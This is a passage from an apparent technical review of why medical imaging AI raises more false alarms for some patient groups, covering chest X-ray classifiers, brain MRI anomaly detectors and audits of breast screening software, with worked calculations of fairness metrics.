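X-ray view is another possible cause. In the standard posteroanterior (PA) view, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. Patients too ill to stand usually get an anteroposterior (AP) image, with the beam passing from front to back. *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) explains that the heart looks larger in AP images and that these images often carry a printed label such as "AP" or "supine". A model can therefore learn that AP images tend to belong to sicker patients.

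Two studies linked the view of a chest X-ray to model errors. *Hierarchical Analysis of Visual COVID-19 Features from Chest Radiographs* (2021) found that, of the attributes examined, view had the strongest association with a model's errors, and AP images had the higher error rate. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) found that AP images were typically hard for a model to classify correctly when the patient was healthy and easy when the patient was sick. This would produce extra false alarms, although the study also found a case where the pattern was reversed.

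View probably explains only a small part of the race gaps. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), 75.9% of white patients' images were AP, compared with 66.1% of Hispanic patients'. If healthy patients had the same mix of views, and the FPR were 30% on AP images and 10% on PA images for everyone, white patients would have an overall FPR of 25.2% and Hispanic patients 23.2%. This two-point gap is far below the median gap of 12 points in MIMIC-CXR.

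Age could contribute too, because Black patients in CheXpert were on average five to eight years younger than white and Asian patients.

To check all these explanations, Lotfinia and colleagues compared race groups within narrower sets of patients and averaged the gaps.

| Patients compared within the same | Models with a significant race gap in FPR |
|---|---|
| Hospital | 114 of 117 |
| Hospital and view | 102 of 117 |
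| Hospital and age band | 103 of 117 |
| Hospital, view and age band | 88 of 117 |

Part of this decline may reflect smaller groups. Most models still had a significant gap after all three adjustments, so hospital, view and age do not fully explain it.

### Shortcuts and demographic cues

Shortcut learning is when a model relies on something that accompanies a disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. For example, a model might recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. It could then flag a patient whose lung has recovered but whose drain is still in place. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists chest drains, side markers, scanner manufacturer and hospital among the cues that models have used. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* reports that some models that seemed to detect pneumonia or COVID-19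 had learned to recognise where the image was taken.

Such cues can produce an FPR gap if they are more common in one group. *RadDiff* (2026) used software to describe differences between chest X-rays of white and Asian patients. The X-rays of white patients more often showed implanted ports for giving drugs, breathing tubes and fluid around the lungs, while those of Asian patients more often showed well-expanded lungs. If a model treats tubes and ports as signs of disease, it will raise more false alarms among white patients.

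A model can also use race itself as a cue. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* showed that neural networks can identify a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray, although radiologists cannot. If a disease model added a fixed amount to the score of everyone in one race group, the AUROC within each group would not change, so equal AUROCs cannot rule out the use of race as a cue.

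Researchers often look for the cause of a gap by freezing a disease model and training a new final layer to predict race from the model's internal features. Success on this test is weak evidence, because the features can contain information about race without the disease score depending on it. Glocker and colleagues found that a disease model's features predicted race with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.80. Features from a network trained only on everyday photographs reached 0.77 to 0.79, and those from a network with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75.

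A better test varies how much demographic information a model holds and measures how its errors change. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained networks to detect disease while adjusting how strongly training promoted or suppressed the learning of the patient's age or race. If the networks that held more of this information also had error rates that differed more between patient groups, the researchers took this as evidence of a shortcut.

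In the NIH data, patients with effusion were only three years older on average than those without, and the age shortcut was weak (a correlation of 0.22 between age information and unequal error rates). Removing some older patients without effusion and some younger patients with it widened the age difference to 11 years and raised the correlation to 0.67. Balancing the ages instead left no significant correlation.

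The same experiment confirmed that the amount of demographic information a network encodes is, by itself, a poor guide to the gap in its error rates. Among networks that could predict age about equally well, error rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on the balanced data and 47% for those trained on the skewed data.

Brown and colleagues also found a race shortcut in a CheXpert model for detecting an enlarged heart. Some versions of the model with less information about race had more equal error rates without losing accuracy. But a skin model that missed more acne in older patients showed no significant sign of an age shortcut, even though acne was much more common in the young, so that gap probably had another cause. Brown and colleagues' measures combine false positives with missed disease, so they do not show how much of the FPR gap came from shortcuts.

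Yang and colleagues found that, across many models, those whose features held more demographic information tended to have larger gaps between groups in missed disease, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than Brown's experiment, because the training settings could have affected both the demographic information and the gaps. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that their models used race. The studies covered different diseases and datasets, so a hospital cannot assume that its own model does or does not use race.

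Removing some of the information about race from the images may not reduce the gap either. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cropped chest X-rays to the area around the lungs. On images from another hospital, this reduced the AUROC for predicting race from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. The average difference in diagnostic AUROC between race groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 on those images but rose slightly on images from the original hospital. They did not report false positive rates, so the effect on predictive equality is unknown.

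### An order of checks

Changing the threshold or retraining the model before ruling out simpler explanations could mean correcting the wrong problem. A sensible order is:

1. Compare the groups within one hospital at a time. If the gap appears only in the combined data, differences between the hospitals are the likely cause.
2. Compare patients with the same X-ray view and of similar age. Check that the remaining groups are large enough to detect a gap. If most of the gap lies between views, thresholds for each view may help, an approach that Lotter used to reduce a gap in missed disease.
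3. Compare the AUROCs and their margins of error. A clearly lower AUROC in one group means that the model separates sick from healthy less well there. Similar AUROCs with narrow margins suggest a shift in scores.
4. Plot the scores of healthy scans for each group. A curve that has moved as a whole suggests a general shift, which a difference in prevalence or a demographic cue could produce. If most of the curve is in the same place but more scans have very high scores, experts should look at those scans for devices, scanner effects and disease that the labels missed.

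The plot can reveal a problem that barely changes the AUROC. In the worked model, suppose 5% of healthy people in group B have a chest drain that gives them scores like those of sick people, while everyone else in the group scores as in group A. Group B's FPR rises from 5% to 7.9%, but its AUROC falls only from 0.92 to 0.90. Raising group B's threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the model would then miss more of the group's disease because of a cue that most people in the group do not have.

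## Finding the cause of a gap in models trained only on healthy scans

A detector trained only on healthy scans cannot learn that a disease is rarer in one group and lower that group's scores, so one of the main explanations for gaps in chest X-ray classifiers does not apply to it. But it scores anything unusual as suspicious, including healthy anatomy that was rare in its training scans.

### How the detector scores a scan

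*A review of deep learning-based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in brain MRI* (Behrendt, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes three approaches, of which reconstruction is the most common. A network compresses a scan, rebuilds it and scores each voxel by how much the two versions differ. It should rebuild healthy tissue well and a tumour badly. A network that copies its input too closely also rebuilds the tumour and so misses it, while one that is too restricted blurs healthy tissue and raises false alarms.

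The second approach compares features, the lists of numbers that a network produces for each image patch. PatchCore, one of the detectors that Frotscher and colleagues tested, stores features from healthy scans and scores each new patch by the distance between its features and the nearest stored ones. In the third approach, developers add artificial lesions to healthy scans and train a network to find or remove them.

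### How the threshold is set

A developer who has only healthy scans can measure a detector's false positive rate but not its sensitivity. To hold the rate at 5%, the developer can score 1,000 healthy scans that were not used in training and set the threshold so that the 50 highest scores are flagged. This fixes only the average:

overall FPR = sum over groups of (group's share of the healthy scans × group's FPR)

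If 90% of the healthy scans come from a group with a false positive rate of 4% and 10% come from a group with a rate of 14%, the overall rate is 5%. The smaller the second group is, the less its false alarms affect the threshold.

Frotscher and colleagues set their thresholds differently, using about 92 scans with tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis or white matter damage. For each detector, they chose the threshold with the best average Dice score, which measures the overlap between the voxels that the detector marks and those that experts marked:

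Dice = 2 × correct marks / (2 × correct marks + false marks + missed voxels)

This method takes missed disease into account but sets no limit on false alarms in healthy people. A detector called RIAD marked about 13% of the voxels in healthy brains as abnormal at its chosen threshold.

### When healthy anatomy is rare in training

Bercea, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI*, trained a reconstruction detector on 434 Siemens scans of healthy white women. They then tested how well it separated people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, changing one characteristic at a time.

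Men had larger reconstruction errors than women, whether or not they had Alzheimer's. The AUROC for distinguishing men with Alzheimer's from healthy women was 87%, but it fell to 62% when the same men were compared with healthy men. Much of the apparent success in the first comparison therefore came from detecting that the patients were men. Plots showed higher errors in men even at ages and brain volumes found in both sexes, so neither age nor brain volume seemed to explain the difference.

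The experiment's results do not include false positive rates, and some groups were very small. For example, there were only 18 healthy Asian women. The area under the precision-recall curve was much lower for men (38%) than for women (65%), but this measure falls when fewer of the test scans show disease, and 28% of the men had Alzheimer's, compared with 52% of the women. The AUROC, which does not depend on that share, was only slightly lower for men (62%) than for women (65%).

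In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) varied one group's share of the training images from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of images the same. They trained 1,560 detectors on chest X-rays labelled as normal from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH collection, leaving out images with tubes or other devices. The test sets had equal numbers of images from each group and equal numbers of healthy and diseased images.

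They considered predictive equality the most relevant fairness criterion for these detectors, because healthy people from under-represented groups tend to get higher scores and therefore more false flags. To compare groups without choosing a threshold, they proposed the subgroup AUROC. At every threshold, it combines the sensitivity for all patients with the FPR for one group. The area under the resulting curve is

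subgroup AUROC = P(a random diseased scan from any group scores higher than a random healthy scan from this group)

Subgroup AUROC compares each group's healthy scans with the same pool of diseased scans, so a difference between two groups can come only from their healthy scans. In the bell-curve example where all of group B's scores are 0.3 higher, the ordinary AUROC, computed within each group, is 0.92 for both. If each group supplies half of the diseased scans, the subgroup AUROC is 0.93 for group A and 0.90 for group B, a difference that reflects group B's extra false alarms.

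Subgroup AUROC does not show which group's disease goes undetected. If a detector gave low scores to everyone in one group, including the sick members, that group would have a high subgroup AUROC even though the detector missed their disease. An auditor therefore also needs each group's sensitivity.

Subgroup AUROC rose almost linearly with a group's share of the training data. The average correlation was 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race. Going from no women in the training data to only women raised women's subgroup AUROC by about 0.09, while going from no men to only men raised men's by 0.05. The researchers could estimate results for intermediate mixtures from the two extremes, with an average error of about 0.006. A second type of detector showed the same linear pattern.

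Training on equal numbers of men and women did not make the results equal. When the NIH training data was half men and half women, the subgroup AUROC was 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. This means a random diseased scan scored higher than a random healthy man's scan 71% of the time, but higher than a random healthy woman's only 60% of the time. Results were most equal when women made up 70% of the training data in CheXpert, 80% in MIMIC-CXR and 100% in the NIH data. The team could compare Black and white patients only in MIMIC-CXR, where results for the two groups did not differ significantly when training was balanced.

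Age had no consistent effect. With balanced training, the detector performed better on older patients in two collections but worse in MIMIC-CXR, where the subgroup AUROC was 0.73 for patients aged up to 31 and 0.63 for those over 60. Meissen and colleagues suggest that some groups' normal anatomy may be harder to learn, or that label errors may differ between groups. Label errors are a plausible explanation in MIMIC-CXR, where the "No Finding" label was least accurate for the oldest patients. More of their "healthy" scans that the detector flagged may therefore have shown real disease.

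Differences by sex and age could also combine. In MIMIC-CXR detectors trained on the hospital's usual mix of patients, the gap between men and women was 0.085 among older patients and 0.042 among younger ones. Older women had the most false alarms.

### Age, sex and scanner in brain MRI

Frotscher and colleagues tested their detectors on 725 healthy people from a study of ageing. They give the number of models as six in the text, but report results for eight. In all eight, the voxel FPR rose with age and was higher in men. The table shows the average rates on T1-weighted scans, one of the two MRI types they used. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread between people.

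| Detector | FPR, men | FPR, women | Men's rate ÷ women's | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAE | 1.05% | 0.60% | 1.8 | 0.77 |
| RIAD | 14.1% | 12.5% | 1.1 | 0.58 |
| UniAD | 4.95% | 3.16% | 1.6 | 0.54 |
| RD | 2.20% | 1.24% | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| ANDi | 0.12% | 0.08% | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| IterMask | 0.49% | 0.33% | 1.5 | 0.21 |
| Disyre | 0.14% | 0.10% | 1.4 | 0.13 |
| PatchCore | 0.17% | 0.11% | 1.5 | 0.10 |

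The researchers conclude that better detectors tended to be less biased. The two best at finding lesions, Disyre and ANDi, have small values of d, but FAE, the third best, has the largest. The pattern also looks weaker in the ratios, because men's rate was still 1.4 times women's with Disyre and 1.5 times with ANDi. Their d is small partly because rates varied so much from person to person. A more accurate detector raises fewer false alarms in both sexes, which reduces the gap in percentage points, but men can still have proportionally more of them.

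FAE was also the main detector in Meissen and colleagues' study, where women had more false alarms on chest X-rays. The same method can therefore disadvantage women in one kind of scan and men in another, so a developer cannot assume that a gap found in one body part will have the same direction in another.

Differences between datasets were much larger than differences between the sexes. PatchCore marked 0.03% of voxels as abnormal in a healthy dataset that resembled its training scans, 0.47% in one from other 3-tesla scanners, and 1.84% in one from older-style 1.5-tesla scanners, about 60 times the lowest rate. For Disyre, the highest rate was five times the lowest. The researchers attribute the poor results at 1.5 tesla to lower image quality and the small number of such scans in training, although the people in these datasets may also have differed. If one patient group more often uses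 a hospital with an older scanner, the scanner alone could produce a large gap between groups.

Scanner differences are unlikely to explain the sex and age results, because the paper lists a single scanner for the whole ageing study. However, older people may have been too rare in training, since about 59% of the training scans came from two cohorts of children and young adults.

### Why more scans may not close the gap

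When Frotscher and colleagues cut the training data to 3%, or 92 scans, the overall FPR barely changed for most of the detectors they retrained. Meissen and colleagues found that training data strongly affected false alarms, but they varied the composition of the training set rather than its size, so the two results need not conflict.

Removing 97% of the scans at random leaves each group's share about the same. A group that makes up 10% of 2,970 scans would still make up about 10% of the remaining 92. The detector would have fewer examples from every group, but what it learns as typical would be similar. For the same reason, collecting 30 times as many scans from the same hospitals would not make that group's scans any less unusual.

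The 3% experiment also measured only the overall FPR, on one healthy dataset similar to the training data, so the gap between groups could have changed without affecting the average much. Meissen and colleagues kept the total number of scans fixed, so adding women meant removing men. Their results therefore do not show whether women benefited from the extra scans of women or from the smaller number of men. A developer could find out by adding scans of women while keeping the number of men constant.

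### From marked voxels to flagged people

Even the lowest rates in the table can mean a lot of marked tissue. A standard brain template has a volume of about 1,670 millilitres, or 1.67 million voxels of one cubic millimetre. A detector that marks 0.1% of them marks about 1,670 voxels. These could form a round lump about 15 millimetres across or be scattered as specks that a radiologist would ignore.

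The spread between people suggests how the marks are distributed. With RIAD, men had an average of 14.1% of the brain marked, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, so nearly every healthy man had a substantial part of his brain marked. With PatchCore, the average was 0.17% and the standard deviation was 0.61 points. Since a rate cannot fall below zero, a few men must have had far more marks than the rest. These figures do not show whether more men than women would have been sent for further tests.

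Processing after the scan also affects the false positive rate. Frotscher and colleagues smoothed each result with a filter that removes isolated marks. On the 1.5-tesla scans, the filter cut ANDi's voxel FPR from 3.7% to 0.5%. An auditor who converts voxel results into a rate per person therefore has to use the same filter as the clinic.

### Whether older people should have the same rate

Healthy brains change with age. Behrendt and colleagues give the example of enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, which are common in older people but may indicate disease in the young. White matter hyperintensities, bright patches often caused by damage to small blood vessels, also become more common with age. *Prevalence and risk factors for brain white matter changes* studied people attending brain screening and found such patches in the deep white matter of 17.5% of those under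 50 and 73.2% of those aged 60 or over.

Frotscher and colleagues therefore probably counted some real patches in older people as false positives. They partly tuned their thresholds to find these patches, but treated every mark in the healthy volunteers as false. A radiologist could check how much this matters by examining the marked areas in a sample of younger and older volunteers. The patches probably do not explain the higher rate in men, because de Kort, Vinke and colleagues reported that women have more of them (*Cerebral white matter hyperintensity volumes*, 2024).

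De Kort and colleagues combined scans from 14,876 people without dementia to calculate the typical volume of these patches at each age. The median doubled about every ten years, and the 75th percentile for a 60-year-old was about the median for a 70-year-old. If a clinic flagged everyone above the 95th percentile for their age and sex, it would flag about 5% of the reference population at every age.

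But people whose scans are typical for their age are not necessarily healthy. People with extensive white matter damage have a higher risk of dementia, stroke and death, even if they have no symptoms. The reference population also included people who had already had a stroke. An age-adjusted norm would flag a 50-year-old but not a 70-year-old with the same damage, although both might benefit from treatment to prevent a stroke.

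Whether the rates should be equal therefore depends on what the clinic is looking for. Enlarged ventricles and ordinary white matter patches are irrelevant if it is looking for tumours, so they should not give older people more false alarms. If it is looking for damage to blood vessels, extensive patches count as disease. Older people will then get more flags, but many will be correct, and predictive equality does not require equal numbers of correct flags.

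For tumours, making a detector's model of a normal scan depend on age is better than raising the threshold for older people, which would also cause the detector to miss some of their tumours. Bengs, Behrendt and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI using Deep Learning*, trained a detector on 1,735 healthy scans and had it predict age as well. The AUROC for finding tumours rose from 84.4% to 92.6%. The healthy and tumour scans came from different collections, so scanner differences may have inflated both figures. A higher AUROC also does not show that false alarms became more equal across ages.

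Adjusting for age and sex can also leave other differences in place. Rutherford, Wolfers and colleagues (2024), in *To which reference class do you belong?*, examined widely used norms for the thickness of the brain's outer layer in 148 regions. For each region, the software calculates

Z = (measured thickness − expected thickness) / expected spread

A common rule counts a Z above 2 or below −2 as extreme. If the norm fits a group and the scores follow a bell curve, the rule flags 4.6% of the group's healthy members in each region. If the group's true average is half a standard deviation away from the norm, the share rises to 7.3%. Even when the norm fits perfectly, a healthy person would have about seven extreme regions on average, so a clinic could not act on every one.

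The norms came from about 58,000 people and adjusted for age, sex and scanning site, but the race of most was unknown. Among young American adults, average scores differed significantly between Black and white participants in 55% of regions. Yet extreme scores were about equally common in Asian, Black and white participants, so a difference in averages does not necessarily produce a gap in false alarms.

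Rutherford and colleagues then built new norms with and without self-reported race. Including race reduced the share of regions with a significant Black–white difference from 51% to 5% in the American data and from 37% to 7% in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The share with an Asian–white difference in UK Biobank fell only from 25% to 19%, and Asian participants still had more extreme scores than the others. Only about 60 of the 29,553 people used to build the British norms were Asian, too few to estimate reliably what is normal for them.

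## What audits of breast screening have found

Audits of breast screening software have had mixed results on whether Black women get more false alarms than white women. Two American audits found that older women get more false alarms than younger women. Several of the largest studies compared software with radiologists instead of comparing groups of women, so they provide little evidence about predictive equality.

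### An audit of women without cancer

Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, ran a program approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on negative tomosynthesis examinations of 4,855 women at one academic centre. None of the women was diagnosed with cancer or atypia (abnormal but non-cancerous tissue) in the next two years. The researchers deliberately chose a mixed sample (27% white, 26% Black, 28% Asian and 19% Hispanic) and picked women at random within that mix. The choice of mix affects the overall false positive rate but not the rate within each group.

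The program, ProFound AI 3.0, gives each examination a case score from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to show cancer. At a threshold of 50, it flagged 816 of the women, or 17%, according to Breastcancer.org's *Age, Race Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Reading by AI* (2024). The table gives the odds ratios for a false positive, adjusted for race, age and breast density. Some of the figures come from the news report *Breast imaging AI algorithm influenced by patient characteristics*.

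| Group | Compared with | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 1.5 (1.2–1.8) |
| Asian | White | 0.7 (0.5–0.9) |
| Hispanic | White | No significant difference |
| Aged 41–50 | Aged 51–60 | 0.6 (0.5–0.7) |
| Aged 61–70 | Aged 51–60 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Aged 71–80 | Aged 51–60 | 1.9 (1.5–2.5) |

Diagnostic Imaging's *Study of Mammography AI Software Notes 50 Percent Higher Likelihood* reported the first of these odds ratios as a 50% higher likelihood, but an odds ratio differs noticeably from a ratio of rates when flags are this common. If the false positive rate was 16.4% for white and Hispanic women, the odds ratios imply rates of about 23% for Black women and 12% for Asian women, and the rates for the four groups average the observed 17%. Black women would then be about 40% more likely than white women to get a false positive.

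The program also estimates each woman's risk of cancer in the next year. By the researchers' definition, this risk score was too high in 5% of the women. The odds of this were 7.9 times as high at ages 71 to 80 as at 51 to 60, and 2.8 times as high in women with extremely dense breasts as in those with fatty breasts. But the risk score takes age and density into account, according to Breastcancer.org. A high score of 2% can be accurate even though a woman with that risk will probably stay healthy. The case score is therefore better for testing predictive equality.

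A sample without any cancers is enough to compare false positive rates, which depend only on healthy women, but it cannot be used to measure sensitivity or PPV. Asian women's lower false positive rate could mean that the program recognises their healthy tissue better, or that it gives all Asian women lower scores and misses more of their cancers. Telling these explanations apart would require a sample that includes cancers.

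The study also does not explain the gap for Black women. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* that the study did not examine the program's training data. RSNA's *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms* includes the example of a 59-year-old Black woman whose examination scored 96 because of calcium in the blood vessels of her breast. A single case cannot show whether such deposits caused the difference between groups.

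### An audit that included cancers

Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model*, tested a rival program, Lunit INSIGHT DBT, on 163,449 examinations from four US hospitals in the Emory network. They used the manufacturer's threshold of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Examinations without cancer | FPR | Sensitivity | PPV |
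|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 74,939 | 7% | 71% | 8% |
| White | 70,091 | 7% | 77% | 9% |
| Asian | 8,536 | 8% | 69% | 6% |
| Under 50 | 37,863 | 5% | 71% | 7% |
| 50–75 | 109,628 | 7% | 72% | 8% |
| 75 and over | 14,485 | 12% | 81% | 8% |

Black and white women had the same false positive rate, although only 4% of the patients in the program's training data were Black. Sensitivity was six percentage points lower for Black women. Brown-Mulry and colleagues report no statistically significant difference in performance by race, but comparing the two sensitivities directly gives a p-value of about 0.01, without correcting for the number of comparisons. An audit of healthy women alone would not have shown the difference in sensitivity. The sensitivities count only cancers found through screening, which leaves out the 105 cancers that appeared within a year of a normal result. The program flagged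 31% of those.

The paper also describes performance as robust across age groups, and the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93 in all three. But healthy women aged 75 and over were more than twice as likely to be flagged as those under 50. The oldest group also had the highest sensitivity, which suggests that its scores were higher overall, for both healthy and sick women. The bell-curve formula gives a similar separation between healthy and sick women in the youngest and oldest groups (d of about 2.2 and 2.1).

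Prevalence could account for the shift. Screening found cancer in 0.48% of examinations of women under 50 and 1.28% of examinations of women aged 75 and over. A score that fully adjusted for this difference would be about 0.47 standard deviations higher in the older group, and the two false positive rates imply a shift of the same size. The positive predictive values are also close, so the extra false alarms among older women came with more cancers found. Long's argument against equalising false positive rates applies well here.

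### Comparing software with human readers

Two British papers from 2026 tested version 1.2 of Google's mammography program. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) applied it to the mammograms of 115,973 women from five screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. They set the thresholds separately for each service and compared the program with the first of the two people who originally read each examination. The program's false positive rate was 5.7% and the first readers' was 4.8%, so the program wrongly flagged about 1,000 more healthy women.

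In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI program replaces the second reader. They analysed data from 45,602 women at two London centres, and 22 readers settled the cases that needed arbitration, the review that decides whether to recall a woman. Before arbitration, counting a flag from either reader, the false positive rate was 11.8% with the program and 8.7% with two human readers. After arbitration, the rates were 3.2% and 3.5% respectively. Arbitration removed most of the program's false alarms, but it also overruled 93 correct flags on women who had cancer or later developed it.

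Neither study found notable differences between the program and human readers in the groups it examined, including those based on age, ethnicity, deprivation and breast density. Warren's two centres closely match two of Kelly's five services in size, scanners and number of cancers. Most of the women were therefore probably in both studies, so the results do not independently confirm each other.

Both teams used a margin of five percentage points to decide whether the program was "noninferior", meaning not unacceptably worse than the human readers. This margin is wide for false positives, given that the five services in Kelly's study recalled only 4.0% of women in total. In a large enough sample, a program could pass with a false positive rate of almost 9.8%, compared with 4.8% for the first reader. That would add about 500 false alarms per 10,000 healthy women. If the first reader's rate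 was 4.8% in two ethnic groups, the program could pass in both with a rate of 4.8% in one and 9.5% in the other.

The results differed by much less than the margin allowed, at least on average. But results within the margin in every group would be weak evidence of equality even if the comparison were between groups of women.

*Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) reports on ARIES, a British study of 306,839 examinations from three centres. The study simulated two ways of using DeepHealth's program as a second reader. Its test was stricter because the margin was 5% of the human result rather than five percentage points. If the same number of cancers were found, a 5% relative fall in PPV would mean only about 23 extra false recalls per 10,000 women. The program passed in every age, density and ethnic group, and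 PPV improved in all of them.

### No worse than the reader, but unequal between groups

The British studies tested the program against human readers within each group, whereas predictive equality compares the groups with each other. If radiologists falsely recall 3% of healthy women in one group and 6% in another, a program with the same rates is no worse than they are in either group, but healthy women in the second group are still twice as likely to be falsely recalled.

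ARIES provides a real example. Oberije and colleagues did not publish false positive rates by group in their main results, but the number of false recalls follows from the cancer detection rate and the PPV:

false recalls = cancers found × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The table applies this to ordinary double reading by humans.

| Group | Cancers found per 1,000 | PPV | False recalls per 1,000, approximately |
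|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 6.2 | 12.8% | 42 |
| 60 and over | 10.2 | 26.2% | 29 |
| Less dense breasts | 7.6 | 19.5% | 31 |
| Dense breasts | 8.9 | 17.6% | 42 |
| White | 9.9 | 19.6% | 41 |
| Non-white | 8.0 | 17.5% | 38 |

Younger women had more false recalls and fewer cancers found, a combination that Long's argument does not justify. Using the program as a supporting reader benefited both groups but did not remove the gap. PPV rose by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points across the groups, but there would still be 35 to 39 false recalls per 1,000 women under 60, compared with 26 or 27 per 1,000 older women. Oberije and colleagues acknowledge that human and AI-assisted reading had the same disparities. They argue that equal outcomes may be impossible where biology differs, and that a program should at least not make any group worse off than current care does. That is a sensible minimum for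 deciding whether to replace a reader, but a screening programme can meet it and still keep all its existing inequalities.

In Kelly's study, the program made recall rates much more equal between women attending for the first time and women who had attended before. The first human reader recalled 11.8% of first-time attenders and about 4.5% of returning women (calculated from the totals). The program would have recalled 7.1% and about 6.4%. The gap narrowed partly because it flagged more returning women, which is the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise, although first-time attenders did benefit.

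Comparing each group only with its own earlier results can also hide a widening gap between groups. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, compared 370,692 American examinations from before DeepHealth's program was introduced with 208,891 from afterwards. Radiologists made the final decisions in both periods. The recall rate rose by 0.99 percentage points among Hispanic women, to about 11.8%, and by 0.48 points among white women, to about 10.1%. The cancer detection rate rose by less among Hispanic women than among white women, so the gap in false recalls widened by more than half a percentage point.

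Louis and colleagues nevertheless report no disparities. After adjusting for age, breast density and the individual radiologist, they found no statistically significant difference in the program's effect by ethnicity. The gap could therefore have widened by chance or because of changes in who attended, but recall rates were unequal before and after.

### Dense breasts, earlier surgery and biopsy clips

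Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do, so it can both hide a cancer and resemble one. In Brown-Mulry's audit, the false positive rate was 5% for almost entirely fatty breasts and 7% or 8% in the three denser categories. The difference in sensitivity was larger, with 77% of cancers detected in breasts with scattered dense tissue and 62% in extremely dense ones, although the densest category had only 51 cancers. DenseBreast-info's *Reduced AI Performance in Dense Breasts* (2026) describes a similar fall in AUROC as density increased in 200,000 Norwegian mammograms read by another program, Transpara.

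Martiniussen and colleagues found extremely dense breasts in 11% of their high-scoring examinations without cancer and 3% of those with cancer. These figures are not enough to calculate a false positive rate by density, which also requires the number of healthy women with dense breasts whom the software did not flag. The radiologists judged 93% of the high-scoring healthy examinations to be normal when earlier mammograms were available for comparison, and 58% when they were not. This suggests that a human check might most benefit women who have earlier mammograms, which excludes those attending for the first time.

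Past treatment has a larger effect than density. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports on 24,427 women screened at one American institution using Transpara, which scores examinations from 1 to 98. The researchers compared two groups, women who had had breast surgery and women with only a biopsy clip (a small marker left where a doctor took a tissue sample), with women who had neither.

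| | Neither | Surgery | Biopsy clip only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 19,287 | 2,647 | 2,493 |
| FPR, scores of 75 and over | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| FPR, scores of 43 and over | 35.6% | 47.9% | 47.9% |
| PPV, scores of 75 and over | 13.6% | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| Cancers per 1,000 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.0 |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 75, women with clips were more than twice as likely as the reference group to get a false flag, but at 43 they were about a third more likely. The researchers did not adjust for age, and the women who had had surgery were on average eight years older than the reference group. Women with clips were only two years older, so age is unlikely to explain much of their higher rate.

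Prevalence cannot explain the extra flags either, because cancer was about equally common in all three groups. The extra flags led to no additional disease being found, unlike those among older women in Brown-Mulry's audit. The researchers describe sensitivity as preserved, but there were only 20 cancers among women with clips, so the 95% interval for sensitivity at the higher threshold is wide, from 22% to 61%.

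Many women with a biopsy clip but no surgery have probably had a false alarm before, since their biopsy did not lead to an operation. If so, one false alarm makes another more likely.

### Whether adjustment explains a gap or excuses it

Some audits test whether race still predicts false positives after adjusting for the women's other characteristics. Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, trained a research model to tell normal patches of a mammogram from patches that radiologists had marked for follow-up. They examined false positives among 7,248 normal patches. With race, age and breast density in the same statistical model, density was a significant predictor, but race and age were not. The risk of a false positive was 1.9 times as high in heterogeneously dense breasts as in fatty breasts, and 2.5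 times as high in extremely dense breasts.

The difference between Black and white women was not significant even before adjustment (p = 0.153), so the results do not show that density explained a gap between them. Only the "other" racial category lost its significance after adjustment, and that change may come from the method. The first test compared error rates across 200 random redraws of the data for each group. If it treated the redraws as 200 separate observations, as the description implies, the test statistic would be about 14 times too large, and trivial differences would look significant. The later test did not have this problem, so some differences could have lost significance without any confounding.

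When adjustment removes a gap, it helps identify the cause. Suppose a program falsely flags 4% of healthy women with less dense breasts and 8% of those with dense breasts, whatever their race. If 40% of healthy women in one racial group and 70% in another have dense breasts, the groups' false positive rates are 5.6% and 6.8%. Adjusting for density removes this gap, so a developer would know to work on reducing false positives for dense breasts. But healthy women in the second group still get false alarms more often, so the program does not satisfy predictive equality.

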